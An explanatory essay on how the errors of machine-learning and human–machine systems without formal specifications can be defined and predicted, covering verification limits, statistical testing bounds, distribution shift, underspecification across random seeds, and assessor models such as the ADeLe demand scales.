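# Predicting the errors of AI and human–machine systems that have no formal specification

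## What counts as an error when there is no specification?

Error prediction in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to work out in advance whether a system will go wrong, in which cases, and how. Some software has a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do or must never do. For example, a program that computes factorials must return 120 for the input 5, and any other output is an error. Most systems that use machine learning have no formal specification. Their behaviour comes from patterns that a training procedure extracts from data, not from rules that a programmer wrote for each case. Most arrangements in which people and such systems share a job also lack one, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the help of a program.

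AI and human–machine systems without a formal specification still fail, and their failures matter to whoever must decide whether to use them or answer for the harm. We need some account of what would count as an error before we can ask how much anyone can know about these failures beforehand.

### How engineers judge conventional software

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that programs behave as required. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes its standard procedure as a check with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment in which it runs, E; and the required property, Φ (phi). A verification tool checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If not, it usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. For a self-driving car, Φ might require the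 car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. A counterexample would be a sequence of traffic events that ends with the car too close to a cyclist.

An error, on this scheme, is a violation of Φ. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing techniques that tolerate some inaccuracy, treats a computation f as a set of input–output pairs and its specification f* as the set of acceptable pairs. The computation is correct if every pair in f is also in f*. The survey distinguishes errors from faults, such as a flipped bit in memory. A fault causes an error only if the resulting input–output pair is outside f*; otherwise the fault is "masked". Without f*, an engineer who finds a fault cannot tell whether it caused an error.

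A specification also determines what should be corrected when it and the artefact disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* cites the philosopher Raymond Turner, for whom something becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If a program disagrees with its specification, the programmer corrects the program, whereas a modeller whose descriptive model disagrees with its object corrects the model. Turner admits that this is an idealisation, since engineers do revise specifications that prove too costly or that misstate what the client wanted.

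### Requirements that nobody has written down

A pedestrian detector is the part of a driving system that picks out people in camera images. Its specification, Φ, would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels for every possible image, including images of people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a van. Seshia and colleagues ask what such a specification could look like but do not offer one. They add that writing one may be impossible for tasks that amount to a version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Developers instead use photographs in which someone has labelled the pedestrians. The labels give the right answer only for those photographs. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour photographs of 1,000 by 600 pixels, so any collection of examples covers practically none of them.

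A translator's requirement, to carry meaning from one language to another, comes from its purpose. A chatbot's requirement comes mostly from its users' expectations, which differ. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023), which proposes error prediction as a research field of its own, points out that general-purpose systems have no single task to verify them against. People also don't always want the output they expect, since someone who asks for a marketing speech may hope to be surprised.

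*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), an essay on combining learned components, observes that developers judge a model by how well it fits the problem, usually measured as accuracy on examples they hope are representative, and that they expect some wrong answers. An image classifier that got one image in fifty wrong might be excellent, while a tax program that got one return in fifty wrong would be defective. Some requirements can still be stated formally, such as certain fairness conditions or the car's minimum distance, but they leave most of the task unspecified.

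Verification is checking that a system meets its stated specification, while validation is checking that it does what people need, whether or not anyone wrote that down. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an app that filters out nuisance calls. The users want fewer annoying calls, and the developers specify a blacklist of call-centre numbers, updated at fixed intervals. A program that implements this specification perfectly passes verification, but it fails validation if it lets through a call centre that has changed its number since the last update. When a system has no specification, there is almost nothing to verify it against.

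Both kinds of checking need a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is right. A second program can serve as the oracle for the factorial program, but a translation needs a bilingual reader, who is slow and may disagree with another bilingual reader.

People can also be part of the system being judged. In a hybrid system, people and an automated system jointly produce an outcome, as a driver and an automatic emergency brake do. (Control engineers, including Seshia and colleagues, use the same term for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.) The S, E, Φ scheme doesn't specify whether the driver belongs to the system, S, or its environment, E. A driver's inattention is a condition the car must cope with, like rain, if the driver is part of E, but a defect of the system if the driver is part of S.

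### Can software err if it ran as written?

When a machine-learning translation system produces an absurd sentence, it has usually executed every instruction correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether it has malfunctioned, and their disagreement goes back to debates about ordinary software.

*Miscomputation*, by Fresco and Primiero, gives the usual classification of errors. Besides hardware breakdowns, it includes slips, such as a typing error in the code; failures, where the programmer had the right idea but encoded it badly; and mistakes, where someone went wrong in thinking through the specification. An error at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012 looks like a failure. The firm installed new software on all its servers except one, where a reused switch set off obsolete code, and it lost $440 million in under 45 minutes. Each of these categories applies only if somebody had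 a definite idea of what the program should do.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, start from the same point and conclude that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one may justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has a harmful and avoidable side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats. Identifying dysfunction requires comparing an item with others of its type. But all copies of a program carry the same instructions, so if one copy performs worse than the rest, the cause must lie in the hardware, and if every copy performs badly, the design is at fault. For example, if a programmer means to multiply x and y but inadvertently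 writes code that adds them, each copy adds correctly and the error is the designer's. Floridi and colleagues allow only that a whole product may misfunction in a loose sense, by comparison with a possible product that does the same job without the side effect.

The argument is strong when someone can point to the intended function, such as x × y, but its implications are much less clear for a system that learned its function from data. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) presents this difficulty as a classroom dialogue. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russia" into Russian as "Mordor", the land of the enemy in Tolkien's novels, and the name of the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as "sad little horse". It had picked up these terms from the language some Ukrainians used after Moscow annexed Crimea in 2014. The pupil Tau denies that this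 was a real error, since the software followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Omega answers that the actual specification must have been to translate well and accurately, which Tau thinks is closer to a marketing slogan. The teacher suggests looking at how Google fixed the service. Beta reasons that if Google cleaned the training data, the program had merely received bad input, whereas if Google changed the algorithm, the program contained a mistake. Epsilon finds it strange that whether something was an error should depend on what Google did afterwards.

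Epsilon also remarks that nobody quite knows when a specification is complete, which is the point most relevant to prediction. People noticed that "Mordor" was an inaccurate translation only after the service had produced it. Any speaker of the two languages could have ruled it out beforehand, but nobody had thought to ask. Small programs have the same problem. Floridi and colleagues print a short program specified to compute the factorial of an integer. It multiplies its input by the factorial of the next number down and stops at 0. Given −1, it never reaches 0. Negative integers have no factorial, but the specification did not exclude them.

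de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for conventional programs. In their view it presupposes that software is a self-contained unit and that the engineer, through it, completely controls the machine. Neither holds today. Software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many people and other programs take part in building and running it, so performance can vary with no hardware failure and no design error. By de Haas and Houkes' own summary, the questions of what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally lack a single clear answer.

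In 2008, a patch for the online game EVE Online used the file name boot.ini, which was also the name of a Windows start-up file. The patch deleted the Windows file, and several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues call this a design error by the game's engineers. De Haas and Houkes, as Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) read them in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, end up blaming the engineers of Windows for letting the patch delete the file. Buda, Manganini and Primiero object that this only moves the responsibility to other engineers.

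Primiero, a co-author of the original argument, has since changed position in a later paper with Buda and colleagues. They hold that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, because training finds the function in the data. One must therefore judge the training data, the training procedure and the resulting model together. Flaws in the data or the procedure are design errors. The model makes a prediction error when its output differs from the true label, and an error of justification when its output is right for a bad reason, as when a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

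Buda and colleagues then distinguish errors relative to the designer from errors relative to the user. An implementation miscomputation occurs when the system badly realises its designer's intentions, and an instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for. When they asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "a person holding a knife", it produced cartoon figures, including a tomato, with wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt produced realistic and accurate pictures. They suspect that an automatic safeguard against violent or biased images caused the first result. If so, the output may have matched the designer's intentions while conflicting with the user's request.

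Predicting errors doesn't require settling whether they are malfunctions. A bilingual reader can mark the Mordor translation wrong and count how often such errors occur, whatever we call them. But the same output can be right or wrong depending on whether it is judged against a label, a user's instruction or a designer's intention, so a forecast of errors means little until the forecaster says which standard applies. The choice of words can still affect accountability. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning as a bug, and warns that talk of unavoidable bugs can help people escape accountability. As new debugging tools appear and norms change, an error once considered inevitable can come to be seen as negligent.

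### What it means to predict an error

Someone predicting errors may want to know any of four things. One is the error rate, the share of cases in which the system fails, which may be enough for an insurer that covers ten thousand cars. A passenger cares about the instance, such as whether the car will fail on tonight's trip over the mountains in fog. Safeguard designers need to know the kind of failure, because a car that stops for no reason requires different precautions from one that leaves the road. A regulator may worry mainly about the worst case, however rare it is.

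People can know how often a system fails without being able to predict when it will fail. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary driving systems, A to F, which all have an average success rate of 62.5%. They chart each system's success against how winding and how foggy the road is. A's success depends on the bends and B's on the fog, so a simple S-shaped curve in one variable (a logistic function) predicts each of them quite well. C and D need both variables. The failures of E and F follow no pattern that such curves can capture, and may follow no pattern at all. A's owner can avoid most failures by keeping to straight roads, whereas F's owner knows only the average success rate. The straight roads are A's operating envelope, the conditions in which people can predict that it works well enough to use.

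*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a definition. Let i be an instance, s the system, u the user and V the validity of the outcome, for example 1 for a safe arrival and 0 for anything else. A predictor p̂ states a probability for V. Let F_b be the family of predictors that one can build within a budget b of data, computing power, time or parameters. In its simplest form, and with L for the scoring rule, the unpredictability Q is

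Q = min over p̂ in F_b of the expected value of L(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

where v is the outcome that actually occurs. In words: take the best predictor that the budget allows, and the average loss that it still incurs is the unpredictability. The rule L must be "proper", which means that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by stating the true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

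Even a perfect predictor can incur a loss. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and a forecaster who knows this says 0.7 every time. The loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for tails, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says some other number q loses 0.21 + (q − 0.7)² on average, which is 0.25 for someone who says 0.5 and 0.30 for someone who is certain of heads. Better data or a better method can bring the squared term down to zero because it comes from ignorance, but the 0.21 comes from chance and cannot be removed.

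With real systems the two are hard to tell apart. If every trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only the 62.5% average has a Brier loss of about 0.234 on each of the six cars. For A, most of that loss comes from ignorance, which looking at the map removes. For F, it might come from chance or from a pattern that logistic curves cannot express. Zhou and colleagues make the definition relative to a family of predictors because some things look unpredictable until somebody finds the pattern. If a system and its surroundings were fully deterministic, some computable predictor would reach zero loss, though finding it could be intractable. What counts as irreducible also depends on what one measures. Buda and colleagues attribute the minimum error of any classifier to factors that nobody observes, so an engineer who starts to record one of them, such as dirt on the camera lens,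 may lower that minimum.

A missing specification adds randomness, because people judging the same output can reach different verdicts. Zhou and colleagues count this as a source of randomness separate from the behaviour of systems and users. If two readers would score a translation differently, nobody can forecast the score perfectly, however well they understand the translator.

A system that always fails has an unpredictability, Q, of zero, so Zhou and colleagues want to weigh predictability against average validity. The definition of Q also serves some of the four aims better than others. If V records only success or failure, Q cannot distinguish between kinds of failure; V would need more values. Worst cases are harder to capture because Q is an average. If a system causes a disaster once in a million uses, a forecaster who always predicts no disaster incurs an average Brier loss of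 one millionth, so by this measure the system is almost perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest finding the worst cases by running the predictor over many possible situations, but that works only if the predictor is accurate in the situations on which it has the least data.

Prediction is also different from explanation. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, engineers may afterwards establish exactly what happened, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. A prediction comes in time to prevent harm, either before the system runs or after it has produced an output but before anyone acts on it. It need not involve any understanding of causes. The curve for car A, for example, contains nothing about why bends give the car trouble. Nor does an explanation always allow prediction. People could trace "Mordor" to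 Ukrainian usage after 2014 without being able to name the next word that would go wrong. Sometimes, though, an explanation does help. In the wolf example, researchers used LIME, a technique for identifying which parts of an input drove a model's decision, to show that the classifier relied on the snowy background. Anyone who has seen that explanation can predict that the classifier will have trouble with a photograph of a dog in snow.

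## Can any method rule out every error in advance?

If engineers could show in advance that a system has no errors, nobody would need to predict them. They might try to prove that every possible run of the system is correct, or test it so heavily that any remaining error must be extremely rare. Both approaches have limits in principle, though people sometimes overstate what those limits show.

### The limits of proof

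Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program called Halts could do this. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it read its own text. Contrary runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary reads its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicted. Halts is wrong in this case, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

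Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result from whether a program stops to what it computes. If some programs have a particular property of input–output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is returning the correct factorial of every positive integer. To see why no algorithm can check for it, take a program P and an input x, and write a new program that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then computes the factorial of its own input. If P stops on x, the new program computes factorials correctly. If P doesn't stop, the new program never returns anything. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program computes factorials could therefore solve the halting problem.

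Both theorems are about a single method that must give the right answer for every program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and so are tools that sometimes answer "don't know". The theorems also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A typical image classifier performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops, and there are only finitely many images of a given size. Any question about its behaviour on those images is therefore decidable in principle by trying them all, but there are too many to try in practice.

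Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, try to show that verification would have no general solution even if the halting problem did. They require a general method to take effort that grows less than exponentially with the size of the program, need no inspiration, run automatically, handle several processes at once and finish in finite time. Their proof concerns the requirement to finish in finite time. Suppose a specification requires a program to do arithmetic, as nearly all business and scientific software must. A "model" of a set of axioms is any structure in which the axioms are true. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that the basic axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many models with different structures, most of which contain numbers other than 0, 1, 2 and so on. Symons and Horner hold that a verifier must show that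 each model of the specification corresponds to some model of the program. Each check takes at least some minimum time, so infinitely many checks would never finish.

A reviewer objected that people who ask for arithmetic don't have the strange models in mind. Symons and Horner reply that nothing in principle stops a specification from including them. They add that one could get infinitely many models from the ordinary numbers alone by repeatedly taking a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute and adding either it or its negation to the axioms. But each such sentence is already either true or false of the ordinary numbers, so only one of the two additions can fit them. The main proof also assumes that every model needs its own check, which is doubtful. Mathematicians regularly cover infinitely many cases in a short proof, such as the proof that the sum of two even numbers is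 even. Turing's result already implies that no method works for all programs, and the new argument gives little extra reason to believe it. Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably nobody who works on verification is pursuing the goal they rule out.

Symons and Horner's point that exhaustive testing would take too long has more practical force. A program with one two-way branch can run in two ways, a program with two branches in up to four, and a program with 300 branches in up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Symons and Horner give the example of a 1,000-line program with a branch every ten lines, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, paths. Testing them all at one per second would take about 10^13 lifetimes of the universe. Even if each test took only as long as light takes to travel a metre, testing them all would take about 10,000 lifetimes. Neural networks branch as well, because a common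 type of artificial neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. A toy network of 300 such neurons therefore also allows up to 2^300 paths, although some combinations may be impossible.

The usual reply is that engineers only need to verify particular programs, which they have designed to be verifiable. A proof also doesn't have to follow the paths one at a time. In model checking, a tool examines a finite description of a system and determines whether the system can reach any state that violates the specification. Symons and Horner report that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states. In one project, a model checker examined the design of a control system meant to help buildings withstand earthquakes and found errors, some of which would have made the buildings less resistant. Engineers can also keep programs short,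 or use a simpler programming language whose programs the tool can always analyse. If a tool can't decide whether a program is correct, they can rewrite the program.

This reply is much weaker for learned systems. Training usually selects a network's weights for accuracy, not for ease of proof, and there are no lines of code that an engineer could simplify to help the tool. Researchers have proved limited properties of particular networks, but proving that a detector never misses a pedestrian would require a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody has. So for most of what people want from a learned system, the lack of a specification prevents a proof before undecidability or the number of paths becomes relevant.

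### What a run without failures shows

Testing requires a random sample of cases and a test oracle that can judge each one, but unlike proof, it does not require a general statement of what is right.

Suppose that a system fails on each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this probability to 5%:

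(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 passes and no failures, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

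Symons and Horner, in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (2017), deny that testers can generally rely on conventional statistics to predict software errors. These statistics treat errors as values of a random variable with a well-defined probability distribution. They argue that someone can always add code to a program, perhaps by accident, whose errors have no such distribution, and that a finite sample might miss that code. A tester therefore can't know that the statistics apply. Symons and Horner recognise only one other method, testing every path, which would take too long for all but the smallest programs.

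Testers can get the randomness they need for a statistical bound from the inputs rather than from the program. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either right or wrong on each input, while its surroundings supply the inputs in a random sequence. If a tester draws inputs at random from a fixed population, the probability that each test fails equals the share of that population on which the program fails, however odd the code. If n such tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The remaining 5% allows for the chance that the sample missed the bad code. The bound holds only for inputs from the same population, and it cannot exclude a failure rarer than about 3/n.

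The second restriction is severe for the most dangerous systems. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more often than about 10^-9 times per flight hour. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains this number. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10^7 hours. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, and regulators want none of these hundred failures to happen in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a rate of about 10^-9 per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

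Butler and Finelli of NASA did the calculation for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for about 10^10 hours on average before it failed. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether the trend in failures during debugging could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Bugs that cause frequent failures tend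 to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times.

The same problem arises in testing driverless cars, though the target is less demanding. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) asks how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a fatal crash to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take about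 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to bound the rates of injuries and minor crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

Engineers can still measure some failure rates. Rushby estimates that random testing can measure rates down to about 10^-4, and notes that engineers have used it to assess a nuclear reactor's protection system. By the 3/n rule, a bound of 10^-4 requires 30,000 tests without a failure, which is a large but reasonable number. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

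Other engineers have quoted 10^-4 or 10^-5 as a fixed limit and attributed it to the 1993 article by Littlewood and Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject this reading. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it, and fast computers now allow far longer simulated tests than was feasible in 1993. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is faithful and the test oracle correct. This doubt is especially important for systems without a specification. For example, a bilingual reader serving as the oracle for translations may misunderstand a legal term and accept the same wrong translation of it every time. Even a million passes would then provide no evidence of how often that error occurs.

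### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/n rule ignores everything the tester knew before the test. Bayesian statistics takes this knowledge into account by starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revising it in light of the results. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this can achieve. If an observer starts with a kind of complete ignorance and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

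t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of surviving the next 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of 10^9 more failure-free hours must already have seen 10^9 of them. A favourable prior reduces the testing time, but the remaining confidence then has to come from the prior. For example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must have more or less believed before the test that the program would last that long.

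A good prior therefore needs evidence of its own. One source is the track record of the method engineers used to build the system. If ten earlier projects used the same method and all met their reliability target, a simple calculation that again starts from ignorance gives the eleventh a 1/12 chance of missing it. This assumes that the projects are similar, and Littlewood and Strigini think nobody knows how to measure similarity for software. Combining such a record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but they find that the improvement isn't dramatic. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

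Formal proof can also contribute to the prior. Rushby develops Littlewood's idea that an assessor might estimate the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. The assessor can pessimistically assume that an imperfect program always fails, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of imperfection. A proof can lower this bound without any testing. It can't remove all doubt, however, because engineers may have proved the wrong thing. In Rushby's view, most failures of safety-critical systems come from mistaken requirements.

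Developers expect some wrong answers from a translator or an image classifier, but perfection may be a realistic hope for a small conventional program that monitors a complex system and intervenes when it detects a dangerous condition. Rushby reports a proof that the probability of both failing is at most the probability that the complex system fails times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor gives the monitor a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most about once in 10 million demands. The monitor needs a precise condition to check, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, and it can protect only against failures that violate that condition.

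### When use differs from the test

Every bound so far assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Suppose a translation system gets 10% of legal contracts wrong and everything else right, and contracts make up 1% of the test. Its failure rate on the test is 0.1%, but a law firm that uses it only for contracts will see a failure rate of 10%. More tests drawn from the original mixture won't correct the forecast. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a measurement from one environment into a prediction for another.

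Learned systems have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, explains that a low error rate on one population implies a low rate on another only if the two populations are related in a known way. In the law firm's case, the mixture of inputs changes but the right translation of each sentence stays the same. Sometimes the right answer changes too, as when a word acquires a new meaning. Then even a test that included the same sentence would be misleading.

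A guarantee can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the system changes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that outputs a set of candidate answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It uses a sample of cases with known answers to decide how large the sets should be, and the guarantee assumes that later cases behave like the sample. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested the method when a language model's settings differed from those used for the sample, such as its level of numerical compression or the randomness of its word choice. On one of four datasets, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the settings matched, but only 64% on average when they didn't. On another dataset the average fell from 91% to 83%, and on a third it changed by only a few points.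 More cautious variants of the method restored the promised frequency in nearly all cases, so the problem can be fixed if someone anticipates the change.

Retraining is a larger change, and it can alter a model's behaviour without altering its test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier identically except for the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the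 standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the corrupted images.

D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in medicine. They trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera, then tested the copies on a fifth type. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The copies also differed in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Two copies had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but a statistical comparison suggested that chance was unlikely to explain the extra variation in accuracy.

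Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. In one earlier study, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink would improve the predictions of any model trained on those photographs, so an engineer who found the defect in one model could expect it in the next. With underspecification, the next model may have a different defect. A failure-free test therefore supports a claim only about the model tested, and a hospital that installs a retrained version with the same score should test that version on its own cameras.

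Researchers have since measured the seed's effect in other settings. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions on up to about 50% of cases in one dataset, but typically on fewer than 20% in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some ways of introducing randomness during training gave models that were both more accurate and more consistent with one another. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

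For language models, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes, and identified outliers among them. Their largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the outliers are weak evidence about the much larger models that people now use. There is some evidence that larger models agree more across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assigned to the next word or word fragment. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models. Reconvergence was faster in larger models. Agreement was less reliable for rare words, which also have the fewest examples in an ordinary test.

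## Can we predict which cases a model will get wrong?

A law firm with fifty machine-translated contracts and time to check only ten needs to know which ten are most likely to be wrong. A low failure rate is little help in choosing them. Predicting which contracts are wrong requires enough past results to find a pattern in the failures.

### Learning from past results

An assessor is a separate model that estimates the chance that another system will succeed on a given instance. To build one, developers run the system on thousands of questions with known answers and record each success as 1 and each failure as 0. They describe each question by a list of numbers, called features, such as its length or how often certain words occur. They then fit a statistical model that converts the features into a probability of success, and test it on questions held out of training. They need a test oracle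 for all of these questions, but not for the ones users ask later. An assessor that uses only the question can also predict success before the system runs.

Researchers usually judge an assessor by two measures. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an assessor forecasts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three questions the system gets right, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two it gets wrong. The success has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random forecasts give about 0.5.

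Someone who knows only the system's average accuracy on these questions, 60%, can do no better than forecast 0.6 for every question. All six pairs are then ties, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Forecasting any other average for every question, however high, gives the same AUROC. For example, a translator's published accuracy of 95% doesn't help the law firm decide which contracts to check first.

The constant forecast does well on the other measure, calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. To calculate it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They find the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. For example, 100 forecasts might fall into two bins. If the 60 forecasts in one bin average 0.9 and 48 of those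 cases (80%) succeed, while the 40 in the other average 0.3 and 14 (35%) succeed, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The constant forecast of 0.6 has a calibration error of zero because 60% of the answers were right. An assessor can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all five forecasts in the first example would make them far too pessimistic but leave the AUROC at 5/6, since their order would stay the same.

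### Rating questions and models on the same scales

The choice of features largely determines whether an assessor works on new kinds of question. If most of the chemistry questions in the training set were hard, an assessor that relies on vocabulary will predict failure on an easy chemistry question too. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes questions by the demands of answering them. Its set of rated questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and the name is now also used for the method.

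The method starts with 18 written rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand from 0 to "5+". Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or keeping track of what other people believe, and five concern areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two rate atypicality and volume, which make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. Volume is the amount of work, so ten simple additions have more volume than one but need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess, with multiple-choice answers being easier. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale means that about a tenth as many people could answer the question. About one person in a hundred could then answer a level-3 question, though Zhou and colleagues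 have left a proper check of these proportions to future work.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For example, suppose Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 instances by hand. After they settled their disagreements, their ratings matched GPT-4o's with an average score of 0.86 on an agreement index where researchers count anything above 0.7 as good.

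Next, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the questions. The weakest answered 10% correctly and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, 84%. They then calculated an ability profile for each model, with one number for each of the 18 demands. To measure a model's knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, and plotted the model's success rate against the level of that demand. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's largest model had an ability of 4.3, so it had an even chance on questions of about that level and did better on easier ones. Adding a thousand very hard questions to the test would lower the model's average accuracy but should barely change this number.

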